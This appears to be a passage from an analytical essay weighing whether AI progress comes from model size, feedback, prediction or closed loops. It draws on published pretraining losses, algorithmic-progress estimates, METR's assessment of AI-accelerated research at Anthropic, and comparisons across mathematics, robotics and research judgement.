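*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) comes closest to a fair comparison of size and feedback, because both draw on the same compute budget, as they do in practice. It holds the compute for reinforcement learning roughly constant and divides it among a larger model, more attempts per problem, more parameter updates, and better evaluation of the answers. It also counts the compute used to run the evaluator and tests whether a different kind of evaluator changes the best division.

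### Four conditions for agency in a very small network

The experiment that most resembles the joint view used a network with fewer than 100,000 parameters. Ye (2026), in *From Prediction to Self*, asked when a system that predicts its inputs begins to distinguish the changes it causes from those it doesn't. The network watched four wavering signals and predicted their next values. In later stages its own output, multiplied by two, was part of the first signal. Ye added one component at a time and reported that the network came to represent its own actions when four conditions held, in this order:

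1. It has a lasting internal state that returns to a stable pattern after a disturbance.
2. Its actions change its later inputs.
3. It receives a trace of its own recent actions, comparable to the sense of where one's limbs are.
4. It learns to perceive before it learns to act.

Ye measures the result by "agency gain", the prediction error of a model that isn't given the action minus the error of one that is. If the first error is 0.5 and the second is 0.2, the gain is 0.3.

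One stage of the experiment allows a two-by-two comparison of the closed loop and outside training. Ye trained the network to signal whether it was currently acting. In one version its internal state determined the action, and in a control version random noise with similar statistics replaced the action. During this training, a simple readout was right 95.3 percent of the time with the loop and 91.9 percent without it. After the training signal stopped, it was right 94.9 and 53.9 percent of the time, respectively. The loop therefore added 3.4 percentage points with outside training and 41.0 without it, an interaction of −37.6 points, so in this case it partly replaced outside correction. Ye argues that the control network lost the information because it didn't need it for prediction. That is not fully convincing, since all the parameters were frozen during the final phase and the network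 could not have unlearned anything.

In another stage, the network could account for its own actions almost perfectly when predicting, but just after it stopped acting, a readout detected the stop in only 12.3 percent of cases. Ye added the third condition because of this gap between prediction and representation. The Newtonian and Keplerian orbit networks showed a similar gap, though they had far more parameters and a very different task.

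However, the four conditions differ from the four capacities of the joint view. The trace of recent actions records what the network did but not how well it did, so it isn't feedback in the sense of the debate. The fourth condition is about the order of training, and Ye recommends it because other schedules worked only with carefully chosen settings. In the final version, the network's core had fixed random connections, so it did not learn its representation.

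Ye tested only one size of network, so the study provides no evidence on whether more parameters could replace any of the conditions. GPT-3 has over a million times as many parameters, and it also learned from text in which people describe their actions and the results, information that four wavering signals don't provide. A system this small can show that two abilities are separable in principle and suggest what to look for in a larger one, but it can't show that a large model must meet the same conditions, or in the same order.

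### Which capacities have been tested together

The four capacities form six pairs. For most of them, the nearest available experiment leaves out something that the joint view needs.

| Pair | Nearest test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Representation and prediction | Orbit networks; Ye's small network | The two come apart, but nobody set each one separately and measured a common result |
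| Prediction and feedback | Gandhi and colleagues; pretraining crossed with reinforcement learning | Small models, mostly on narrow tasks |
| Feedback and closed loops | Ye's small network | It measures one readout, not general ability |
| Prediction and closed loops | Deep networks trained live or on recordings | The tasks changed along with the loop |
| Representation and feedback | None with all four scores | Whether better internal states make rewards more useful |
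| Representation and closed loops | None with all four scores | Whether better internal states make acting more useful |

The evidence is strongest for prediction and feedback, because Gandhi and colleagues changed what the model had learned and then applied identical rewards. The experiments on deep networks tested the widest range of factors: size, the objective, the quality of experience and, in some cases, training without a live environment. However, no single design crossed all of these. Changing the objective also altered prediction and feedback at once, since one method learned which states follow from an action and the others learned from reward.

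None of these studies varies all four capacities, so the claim that they must improve together remains untested as a whole. Testing size and the four capacities at two levels each gives 32 combinations. With a standard statistical design, researchers could run a carefully chosen half of these and still estimate each factor's own effect and every interaction between two factors, provided that interactions among three or more are negligible. A university laboratory could run those 16 combinations with models the size of Gandhi and colleagues'. It would be harder to find a task on which all five factors can be changed independently.

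## The record of frontier language models since 2022

The strongest language models show what very large budgets can achieve, but their history is not a controlled experiment, because a new model usually combined more compute, different data, newer methods and a longer second stage of training. Outsiders also lacked one of the most useful measurements, because companies kept their pretraining losses secret. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs within two weeks of each other.

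### OpenAI's published losses

Pachocki released the log-perplexity of 13 models that OpenAI had trained since GPT-3.5, all measured on code from the company's own codebase that it had kept out of training. The figures support his view that AI's advances come mainly from better compression of data. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values, in nats per token, which convert as follows:

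| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| The model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% |

The differences look small because they are averages over single tokens. For a program of 100 tokens, a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 makes the whole text e^(100 × 0.15), or about 3.3 million, times as probable. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reports that OpenAI researchers expect small improvements in loss to change a model's behaviour disproportionately, and this effect may be part of the reason. But the chance of producing a working program rises far less, because the calculation covers one exact text and a programmer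 can write the same program in many ways.

The losses also don't explain why mathematical ability appeared at a loss of 0.76 rather than 0.85. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objecting that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). They fitted two straight lines, leaving out an unreleased model. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. At the later rate, it would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in five to six months.

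The first line averages over uneven progress. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was 0.08, more than three and a half years of progress at 0.022 a year. GPT-5.2 came out almost three years after GPT-4 and, as Mowshowitz points out, had nearly the same loss. Pretraining at OpenAI therefore seems to have improved sharply, then stayed about the same apart from GPT-4.5, and then improved sharply again from GPT-5.3 onwards.

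In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) offers a fairly ordinary explanation for the second improvement. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research to computing capacity it already had, in several steps that may have overlapped. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model known as Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis and criticises METR for leaving it out. If gw is right, the sudden fall came from a delayed increase in scale together with two years of better methods, and research itself need not have become seven times as fast.

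The published chart can't separate the effects of scale and method because its horizontal axis shows dates. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot with training compute on that axis, but nobody outside OpenAI can draw it. On such a plot, models that differed only in scale would lie along one descending curve, and a better method would put a model below it.

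### Equal losses, unequal abilities

GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 come close to a controlled comparison. According to Lorica, they had roughly the same pretraining loss (a measure of how well the base model predicts text), but GPT-4o scored 127 for capability and o3 scored 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. These scores appear to be from Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many tests and gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 and GPT-5 150. On that scale, the gap between GPT-4o and o3 is slightly larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

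The same pattern holds over the longer period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the shift to reasoning models, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. However, a company can use better pretraining to make a model cheaper instead of more capable. If GPT-5.2 reached GPT-4's loss with far fewer active parameters, pretraining improved in a way the chart doesn't show.

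Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured how common such gains are among models that anyone can download. The sample was 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted this equation:

capability index = a + b × (log-perplexity of the base model) + c × (release date)

The estimate of c was 6.9 points a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.8 to 9.0. If two models were built on equally good base models, the one released a year later would score about 7 points higher. The best open-weight models gained 13.3 points a year over the same period, so 52 percent of that gain (with an interval of 35 to 75) did not depend on better prediction of text.

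The equation explained 90 percent of the variation in scores without a term for parameter count. Larger networks may well have helped these models, but probably mostly by lowering loss. The other half of the gains is harder to attribute. It includes the effects of reinforcement learning, longer reasoning for each answer and imitation of stronger models. Because the equation only adds its terms together, it can't show whether better prediction makes reinforcement learning more valuable.

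Pachocki could reply that these gains only bring out abilities the model acquired in pretraining. He notes that letting a model reason at length doesn't lower its perplexity. Raschka describes a similar split, in which pretraining supplies knowledge, later training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software lets the model apply it. This is reasonable, but it doesn't show that pretraining deserves most of the credit, because if a model lacks access to its knowledge, improving that access makes it more capable.

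### GPT-4.5 as a test of a larger base model

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and called it its largest model so far. It had no training in long reasoning, which makes it the best public test of what a much larger base model could do by itself. OpenAI's launch announcement compared it with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small model trained to reason:

| Test (percent correct) | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
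|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 38.2 | 62.5 | 15.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 53.6 | 71.4 | 79.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing real software) | 30.7 | 38.0 | 61.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3 | 36.7 | 87.3 |

The larger model beat GPT-4o on every test, so scale still helped. It did best on tests that require remembering facts, which fits the experiments on how much a parameter can store. But the small model with reasoning training was far ahead of it on competition mathematics and software repair.

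OpenAI did not disclose GPT-4.5's parameter count, and the model also used more compute than its predecessors, so its results are evidence about scale, not parameter count alone. The table also has no score for a large base model with the reasoning training of its day, which a two-by-two test would need. The nearest substitute is GPT-5.5, whose pretraining loss was similar to GPT-4.5's according to Mowshowitz, but OpenAI released it in 2026 with newer methods. GPT-4.5's results show that size alone was a poor way to improve reasoning in early 2025, but they don't show how much size adds once a model has learned to reason.

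### Why losses from different laboratories don't compare

Kaplan answered OpenAI's disclosure by publishing a loss curve for Anthropic's models. Loss falls over time at both companies, but readers can't compare the two curves to see which company is ahead.

The first obstacle is that laboratories cut text into tokens differently. Suppose company A's system divides a file into 1,000 tokens, and its model has an average loss of 0.80. Company B's system divides the same file into 800 longer tokens, and its model has an average loss of 0.95. The total for the file is:

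A: 1,000 × 0.80 = 800 nats

B: 800 × 0.95 = 760 nats

B has the worse loss per token but compresses the file better. Dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters makes the two comparable. If the file has 4,000 characters, A's loss is 0.20 nats per character and B's is 0.19. Ivanov made a similar adjustment to the open-weight models' losses, so that how each model splits text into tokens made no difference.

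The same problem could distort a single company's curve. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published losses may not correct for this. If the new method produced 5 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicted text as well as GPT-4 would show a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That increase equals more than two years of progress at METR's earlier rate, so part of the apparent standstill could be an artefact. But a change made in 2024 could not by itself produce a break in 2026.

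The result could also depend on the test text. OpenAI used its own code, which no rival can use, and it acknowledges that the sample is small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the curve's shape might be an artefact, and pointed out that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss especially on code. Ivanov compared the open-weight models' losses on web text, code and a miscellaneous collection, all written after the models' training data ended. The three losses were strongly correlated, and the choice of text hardly affected the result. This is fairly reassuring about code as a measure, but it doesn't check OpenAI's own sample.

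A company could also deliberately raise a model's loss without making the model much less capable. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never outputs the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur, but it could be arbitrarily capable in every other respect.

### Anthropic's account of compute and methods

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because it predicts how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a limit on loss would not cover reinforcement learning, and a company at the limit could use the wait to find better ways to train, as Lorica notes in summarising the argument.

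Kaplan also disclosed more about the causes of progress than leading laboratories usually do, writing that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier. That is at most about 320 times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3. Public estimates of the compute used for Claude models have typically been too high.

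Because of those overestimates, analyses that rely on outside estimates of compute could give compute too much credit and methods too little. Suppose a new model performs as well as one that would need 10²⁷ operations with older methods. An outsider who believes the new model used 3 × 10²⁶ will credit better methods with a 3.3-fold saving. If it actually used 5 × 10²⁵, the saving was 20-fold.

Kaplan nevertheless described compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because they concern different uses of compute. A laboratory needs it for the final training run and for the many smaller experiments that show which methods work. A company could keep the compute for its final run steady, use more for experiments, and make rapid progress that an outsider would attribute to methods alone.

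His disclosure is strong evidence against the claim that ever larger training runs have driven recent progress at Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about the role of data, since better data normally counts as algorithmic progress. It also comes from a company with a commercial interest in the debate over how to limit AI, and outsiders can't check the figures behind it.

### How researchers estimate algorithmic progress

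Davidson uses invented numbers to show how companies probably measure algorithmic progress. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. It then uses the scaling curve for its 2025 methods to work out that those methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model:

saving = 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3

A second calculation holds compute at its 2025 level. The company trains a smaller version of the 2026 model with 10²⁵ operations and finds that the old methods would have needed 2.5 times as many to match it. Both figures describe the same year of research, but the first is larger because some of the new methods work better at larger scale, so it includes part of the benefit of the extra compute. The 2.5-fold figure is the relevant one for estimating what would happen if compute stopped growing.

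Outsiders rarely have a company's scaling curves, so they compare published models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the compute needed for a given loss halves about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) put many tests on one scale of capability and estimated a reduction of about sixfold a year.

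Aaron Scher's forum post *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher figure in its title. The figure is for how quickly the compute needed to match an ability falls after a leading model has reached it. If one model set a record with 10²⁵ operations and another matched it two years later with 10²³, the catch-up rate would be tenfold a year. A company catching up knows the goal is achievable and can train its model on the leading model's answers. Neither advantage helps the leader make its next model, so catch-up can be fast even if progress at the frontier is much slower.

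Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress*, doubts that the published rates all measure the same thing. New network designs, faster software, better text and imitation of stronger models can all be counted as algorithmic progress. Faster software, for instance, saves money by letting a chip finish the same calculation sooner, but it doesn't reduce the number of operations.

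The choice of estimate largely determines how much credit compute gets. Suppose training compute for the leading models grew fourfold a year. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied gains add up, better methods would then account for these shares of progress:

| Estimated yearly saving | Share due to methods |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | ln 3 / ln 12 = 44% |
| 6-fold | ln 6 / ln 24 = 56% |
| 60-fold | ln 60 / ln 240 = 75% |

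The last row would be wrong if the 60-fold rate applies only to catching up. The other two rows still differ on whether compute or methods contributed more.

The gains attributed to "methods" also include gains from better data. Patel and Han (2026) measured the two separately in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public body of training text. They then trained small models on combinations of recipes and texts from different years, using up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and newer recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. Together they reduced it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. On a logarithmic scale, about two thirds of that reduction came from data.

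The sum of a recipe effect and a text effect explained 88 percent of the variation in scores, so a newer recipe helped even without newer text. This is some evidence against complementarity, at least between these two factors and at this size.

Patel and Han warn against applying the result to the largest models. Small networks have little capacity, so they gain a lot from carefully filtered text, while large ones can probably learn from text of mixed quality. More importantly, much research on design has aimed to keep training stable and affordable with more parameters, longer inputs and larger clusters of chips. An invention whose main benefit is to make a run of 10²⁵ operations possible shows little benefit in a test at 10¹⁹. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over older networks grew with compute, which is consistent with this.

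### The acceleration of 2024

Progress on several measures sped up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that shoots upward at a fixed date, on four measures of capability. It fitted each curve to earlier data, checked how well the curve predicted the next six months, and repeated the test with later models added.

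Three of four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration: Epoch AI's capability index, an index of mathematics tests, and METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. On these three, two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, usually gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started with a sudden jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, though it also had just one year of data from before the reasoning models.

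METR originally estimated that models' time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons* describes a later estimate that the time horizons of models from 2024 and 2025 doubled about every three and a half months, or grew roughly tenfold a year.

The timing of the acceleration doesn't show that reinforcement learning caused it, because several things changed within a few months. Epoch AI lists heavier use of reinforcement learning, more computation for each answer, and models that write out their reasoning. The three measures of progress also aren't independent, since all of them rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and laboratories have concentrated their training. The slope of an index means little by itself, because statistical assumptions determine how many points correspond to a given improvement.

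Comparing companies gives a better clue to why progress sped up. A comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the forum user nostalgebraist has kept since 2024, notes that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no break then, but sped up by about the same factor of two in late 2025. Each company's progress was roughly linear before and after its own break. nostalgebraist asks why both breaks shouldn't be explained by large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, with Anthropic adopting it later.

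This is a stronger argument than a single coincidence in time, because an industry-wide cause, such as better chips, should have affected both companies at the same time. But two breaks are still very few cases, the data around them are sparse, and Anthropic has not published how much reinforcement learning it did in each period. The later break also has at least two plausible causes, because by late 2025 AI coding agents had become good enough to help with research.

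If reinforcement learning caused the faster pace, that pace might not last. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* suggests that compute for reinforcement learning was tiny compared with pretraining and then rapidly caught up. Once the two were about equal, this source of growth would end, leaving progress less than a year ahead of the older trend. METR's estimate for Anthropic in late 2026 shows no such slowdown, but a company that began scaling up reinforcement learning later would also finish catching up later.

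The record counts against the parameter view, because capability improved faster during years when OpenAI's pretraining loss barely changed. The joint view fits the record better, since feedback improved and the gains were largest where feedback is easiest to supply. The scale view can also explain the record, because reinforcement learning and longer reasoning both use compute, though pretraining scaling laws don't describe this kind of compute.

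### What developers have disclosed about size

OpenAI published no parameter count for GPT-4 or GPT-4.5, so outsiders cannot use these models to test directly whether progress comes mainly from parameter count. Developers of open-weight models do publish parameter counts, and the figures below come from their technical reports. Compute is calculated as six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens.

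| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 175 billion | 0.3 trillion | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |

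Between GPT-3 and Kimi K2, total parameters grew almost sixfold, active parameters fell by more than four fifths, and training text grew about fiftyfold. Both parameter counts changed by a much smaller factor than the amount of text. Total counts have risen further since then, as with Kimi K3.

Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V3 came out about five months apart. Llama had eleven times as many active parameters and took more than eleven times as much compute to train. In the comparison that DeepSeek published, both scored between 88 and 89 percent on the MMLU exam questions, and DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.2 percent on MATH-500 against Llama's 73.8. DeepSeek tuned V3 partly on solutions from its own reasoning model, so feedback contributed indirectly. V3's larger total number of parameters may also have helped, but the results are hard to explain by compute or active parameters.

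Kaplan's disclosure allows a rough limit on Anthropic's models. At the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, 10²⁶ operations would train about 910 billion active parameters:

6 × N × 20N = 10²⁶, so N ≈ 9.1 × 10¹¹

Companies usually train smaller models on more text, because smaller models are cheaper to run. Patel and Han estimate that the ratio of tokens to parameters can be up to a hundred times the recommended one. At that ratio, 10²⁶ operations would train a model with only about 91 billion active parameters, on 180 trillion tokens. So a model trained with fewer operations than that probably has well under a trillion active parameters, though its total parameter count could be several times larger than its active count.

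### Research, compute and AI assistance

In late 2026, METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic investigating whether AI was speeding up the company's research. It interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute and AI use. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

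*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. METR tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

The estimate is fragile, because other reasonable analyses of the scores gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers lowered it to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for the 1.4 figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.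 The late arrival of reinforcement learning, which is nostalgebraist's explanation, would also account for part of the rise.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for such an acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it as progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI rather than extra compute or other inputs. Earlier in the week that Cotra's piece was published, Anthropic had stated in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, but Cotra judged that it already had. In an amended filing on 10 November 2026, Anthropic said that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones.

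Even if AI does much of the work, the credit may not belong to AI alone, because testing new methods takes compute. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI-safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Here labour includes people and AI. To double the rate of progress through labour alone, a company would need about 3.5 times as much labour. If it increased research compute in proportion, it would need only twice as much of each. Labour would then contribute a factor of 1.46 and compute a factor of 1.37. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them, and that accounting for this brings AI's share of the acceleration below half.

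This is consistent with METR's finding on training compute, because research compute is a different quantity. But it makes dividing the credit somewhat arbitrary. If Anthropic bought more research compute because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI was also an indirect cause of the gains from that compute.

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) model algorithmic progress as dependent on spending on compute. Time horizons in their model therefore grow in proportion to the growth of compute, and slower growth in compute would also slow algorithmic progress. Under one projection of OpenAI's compute, models would reach 80 percent reliability on month-long tasks seven years later than the simple trend suggests.

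That forecast depends mostly on the assumption, which excludes the possibility that AI could speed up research without more compute. METR's assessment provides some evidence on that possibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among the assessment's central conclusions that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. However, Anthropic did not hold research compute fixed while AI assistance increased, so its experience can't show how far methods could advance without more compute.

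## Where AI has advanced quickly and where slowly

Indexes of overall capability don't show how much AI's abilities differ between fields, and those differences offer another way to test the three views. A model has the same parameters whether it writes proofs or controls a robot, so its parameter count alone can't explain why it does one well and the other badly. If feedback and closed loops drive progress, AI should advance fastest where answers are easy to check and actions are easy to try, because developers can then run millions of attempts and reward the ones that succeed.

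| Field | Checking an answer | Trying an action | Predicted progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics with formal proofs | A program checks every step | Costs only computation | Fast |
| Software | Tests run in seconds or minutes | Costs only computation | Fast |
| Simulated robots | The simulator measures the result | Costs only computation | Fast |
| Real robots | A camera or a person checks | Takes time and can cause damage | Slow |
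| Judging research proposals | Experts disagree, and results take months | Requires doing the research | Slow |

### Mathematics, software and everyday work

Mathematics and software fit the prediction well. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that its model of the same name scored 98 percent on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest level of an advanced mathematics test, and 100 percent on the cybersecurity test ExploitBench. OpenAI also reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, in which it has to operate a computer. These tests have no common scale, so the difference between 98 and 72.6 doesn't measure how far computer use lags behind mathematics.

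Models do less well at work that has no automatic check. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch AI's standard for an employee, not even the two named in the title, which lead Epoch AI's capability index.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The joint view predicts this widening gap, but other causes could also produce it. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability.

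### Judging research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored each from 1 to 5, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. At first, the researchers agreed with one another only 53 percent of the time. After the discussion, agreement rose to 68 percent among judgements in which they were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which the scores differed by at least two points, and estimated that another researcher would agree with 77 percent of them.

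Baig and colleagues found that the best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60 percent, and the weakest with about 41 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, and each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in November (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, 2026), and two scored near chance and one below it. This kind of judgement therefore showed no sign of improving over those months, while models became much better at mathematics.

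The test is small, however, and its correct answers are just the researchers' preferences. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones worked, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would lose points for disagreeing with them. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable used few tokens and couldn't search the web. Some of the models' errors may also be systematic. Fable 5 was right on 69 percent of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it was right on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, in pairs answering the same question, models give too much weight to how directly a proposal answers it.

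*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), another study of AI safety research, provides a contrast. AI agents at Anthropic looked for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception, in small models. A score measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect one each method closed. The agents' best methods beat ideas from experienced researchers, and one that reduced deception still worked on a model 4.5 times as large.

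Both studies appeared in August 2026 and concern the same field, so differences in training text or investment are less likely to explain the contrast. But the tasks differ, since one is to judge ideas and the other is to produce methods. An agent that can't predict which of twenty ideas is best can try all twenty and keep the highest-scoring one. Feedback then makes up for poor judgement, which supports the importance of feedback but suggests that feedback and judgement are partly substitutes.

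### Robots

Robots have advanced faster than the prediction suggests, at least on narrow jobs. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 percent success. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested general language models by having them control a simulated humanoid on ten tasks. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

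The real robot may have done better than the simulated one because it ran models made for robotics and repeated one kind of job, while the simulated robot used a general language model for ten different tasks. These results therefore don't necessarily contradict the prediction. Simulation helps only if developers use it for training, as they did for the self-play driving policy.

The cost of failure also affects what counts as good performance. If a robot succeeds with each part 96 percent of the time, its chance of handling 50 parts in a row without a mistake is

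0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 13 percent

A system that solves one mathematics problem in ten may still be valuable, because mathematicians can discard the failed proofs, but a robot that packed one part in ten correctly would be useless. AI therefore appears further ahead in mathematics than in robotics partly because people can select the successes.

### Data, investment and measurement

The fast fields also have more training data. Books, papers and public code contain huge numbers of proofs and programs, whereas the large robot collection used for RoboJEPA held 6,692 hours of recordings. A shortage of data could explain slow progress in robotics even if feedback made no difference. It explains the TASTE results less well because there is plenty of text about research, though little of it records experts choosing between two proposals.

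Some fields may have advanced faster because companies worked harder on them. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) suggests this for audio. The startup Sesame AI built voice models that far outperformed those of the leading companies, so the leaders' weakness probably came more from giving audio low priority than from any special difficulty. But the effects of investment and feedback are hard to separate, because companies have good reason to invest in fields where they can train cheaply and show rising scores.

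Progress is also easier to see where it is easier to measure. On TASTE, even another researcher would score only about 77 percent, and much improvement can be missed within a margin of 10 points. In fields without an agreed test, rapid progress might go unnoticed.

Developers could separate these explanations by spending the same amount on two fields with similar amounts of data, one with automatic checks and one without. They could also withhold the checks from some training runs within a single field. The differences between fields fit the joint view, but they can't show how much of the lead comes from feedback.

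### Mathematics from a single prompt

OpenAI's results of 6 October 2026 fit the prediction less well. The company posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model that solved or made progress on 372 mathematics problems. Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (2026) that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. It therefore solved or made progress on roughly 9 percent of them, usually without anyone correcting it.

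Only about 45 percent of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof, according to the Xena Project (2026). OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. People therefore had to check most of the model's proofs by reading them, which is slow and expensive.

These results are strong evidence that a system can do original mathematics without outside correction while it works. They count against the version of the joint view in which every advanced ability requires a closed loop through the outside world. Feedback may still have been important in training, and a single prompt can start a long process in which the model finds and corrects its own mistakes.

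Ability in mathematics also doesn't guarantee ability in a closed loop. GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a decades-old problem about networks of points and lines. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the same model scored 7.8 percent on a set of simple two-dimensional games.

### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Those games belong to a series of tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, so the tests avoid specialist knowledge and give every puzzle its own rule. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a pattern before and after a change. It must work out the rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. The solver has two attempts,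 and a single wrong square makes an answer wrong.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) traces the scores up to February 2026. On ARC-AGI-1, they stayed below 20 percent until 2024, then passed 96 percent. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, requires combining several rules. All types of system scored two to three times lower on it than on ARC-AGI-1, which Vahdati and colleagues took as a sign of fundamental limits in how systems combine what they have learned.

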